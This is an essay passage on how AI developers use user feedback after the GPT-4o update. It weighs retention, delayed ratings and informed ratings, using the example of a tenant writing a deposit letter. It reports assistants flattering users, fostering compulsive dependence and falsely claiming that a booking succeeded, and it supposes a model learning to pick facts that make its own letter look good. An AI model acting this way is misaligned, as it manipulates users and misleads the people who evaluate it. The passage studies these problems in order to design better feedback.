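After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The obvious long-term signal is retention, meaning whether people keep using the product. Measuring it doesn't require ratings, so it covers satisfied users and those who never give feedback. Retention may also fall if a model annoys people with constant flattery.

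But people may also return because they have become dependent on the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who consulted Claude compulsively about everyday decisions and were distressed at the thought of losing access. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 1.4 per cent of the discussion they studied concerned addiction to ChatGPT's affirmation. The tenant's case shows how misleading retention can be. If a good letter gets her deposit back within a week, she may have no reason to open the assistant again, whereas if a furious one starts a feud, she may come back every day for advice.

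Retention is also hard to learn from. If the tenant reads 40 responses in her first week and returns in the second, credit for that one return has to be divided among all 40, and she may have returned mostly for other reasons. Han and colleagues report that signals this distant from any particular response are much harder to model than hearts.

Developers can also ask users for feedback later. Two weeks after she sends the letter, the tenant knows whether the landlord paid, so her answer is closer to informed endorsement than her thumbs-up was. Choosing at random whom to ask removes one source of self-selection, though not everyone will reply. The answers would be too few to train on directly, but checking a model takes far fewer answers than training one. A developer needs about 290 answers for each version to detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share of users who still approve,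 with the same error rates as in the earlier A/B tests.

Some users can be better informed without delaying the rating. A travel company could show the customer the actual state of the booking before asking for a rating, and the customer would then give a thumbs-down to a false claim that the booking succeeded. An assistant could point the tenant to the inventory and the relevant law before asking which letter she prefers. This works only if the information is available and correct. The same model also shouldn't both write the letter and choose what she sees, since it could learn to select facts that make its own letter look good. Delayed ratings can still be misleading, because if the landlord never replies, the tenant may blame a letter that was as good as any she could have sent.
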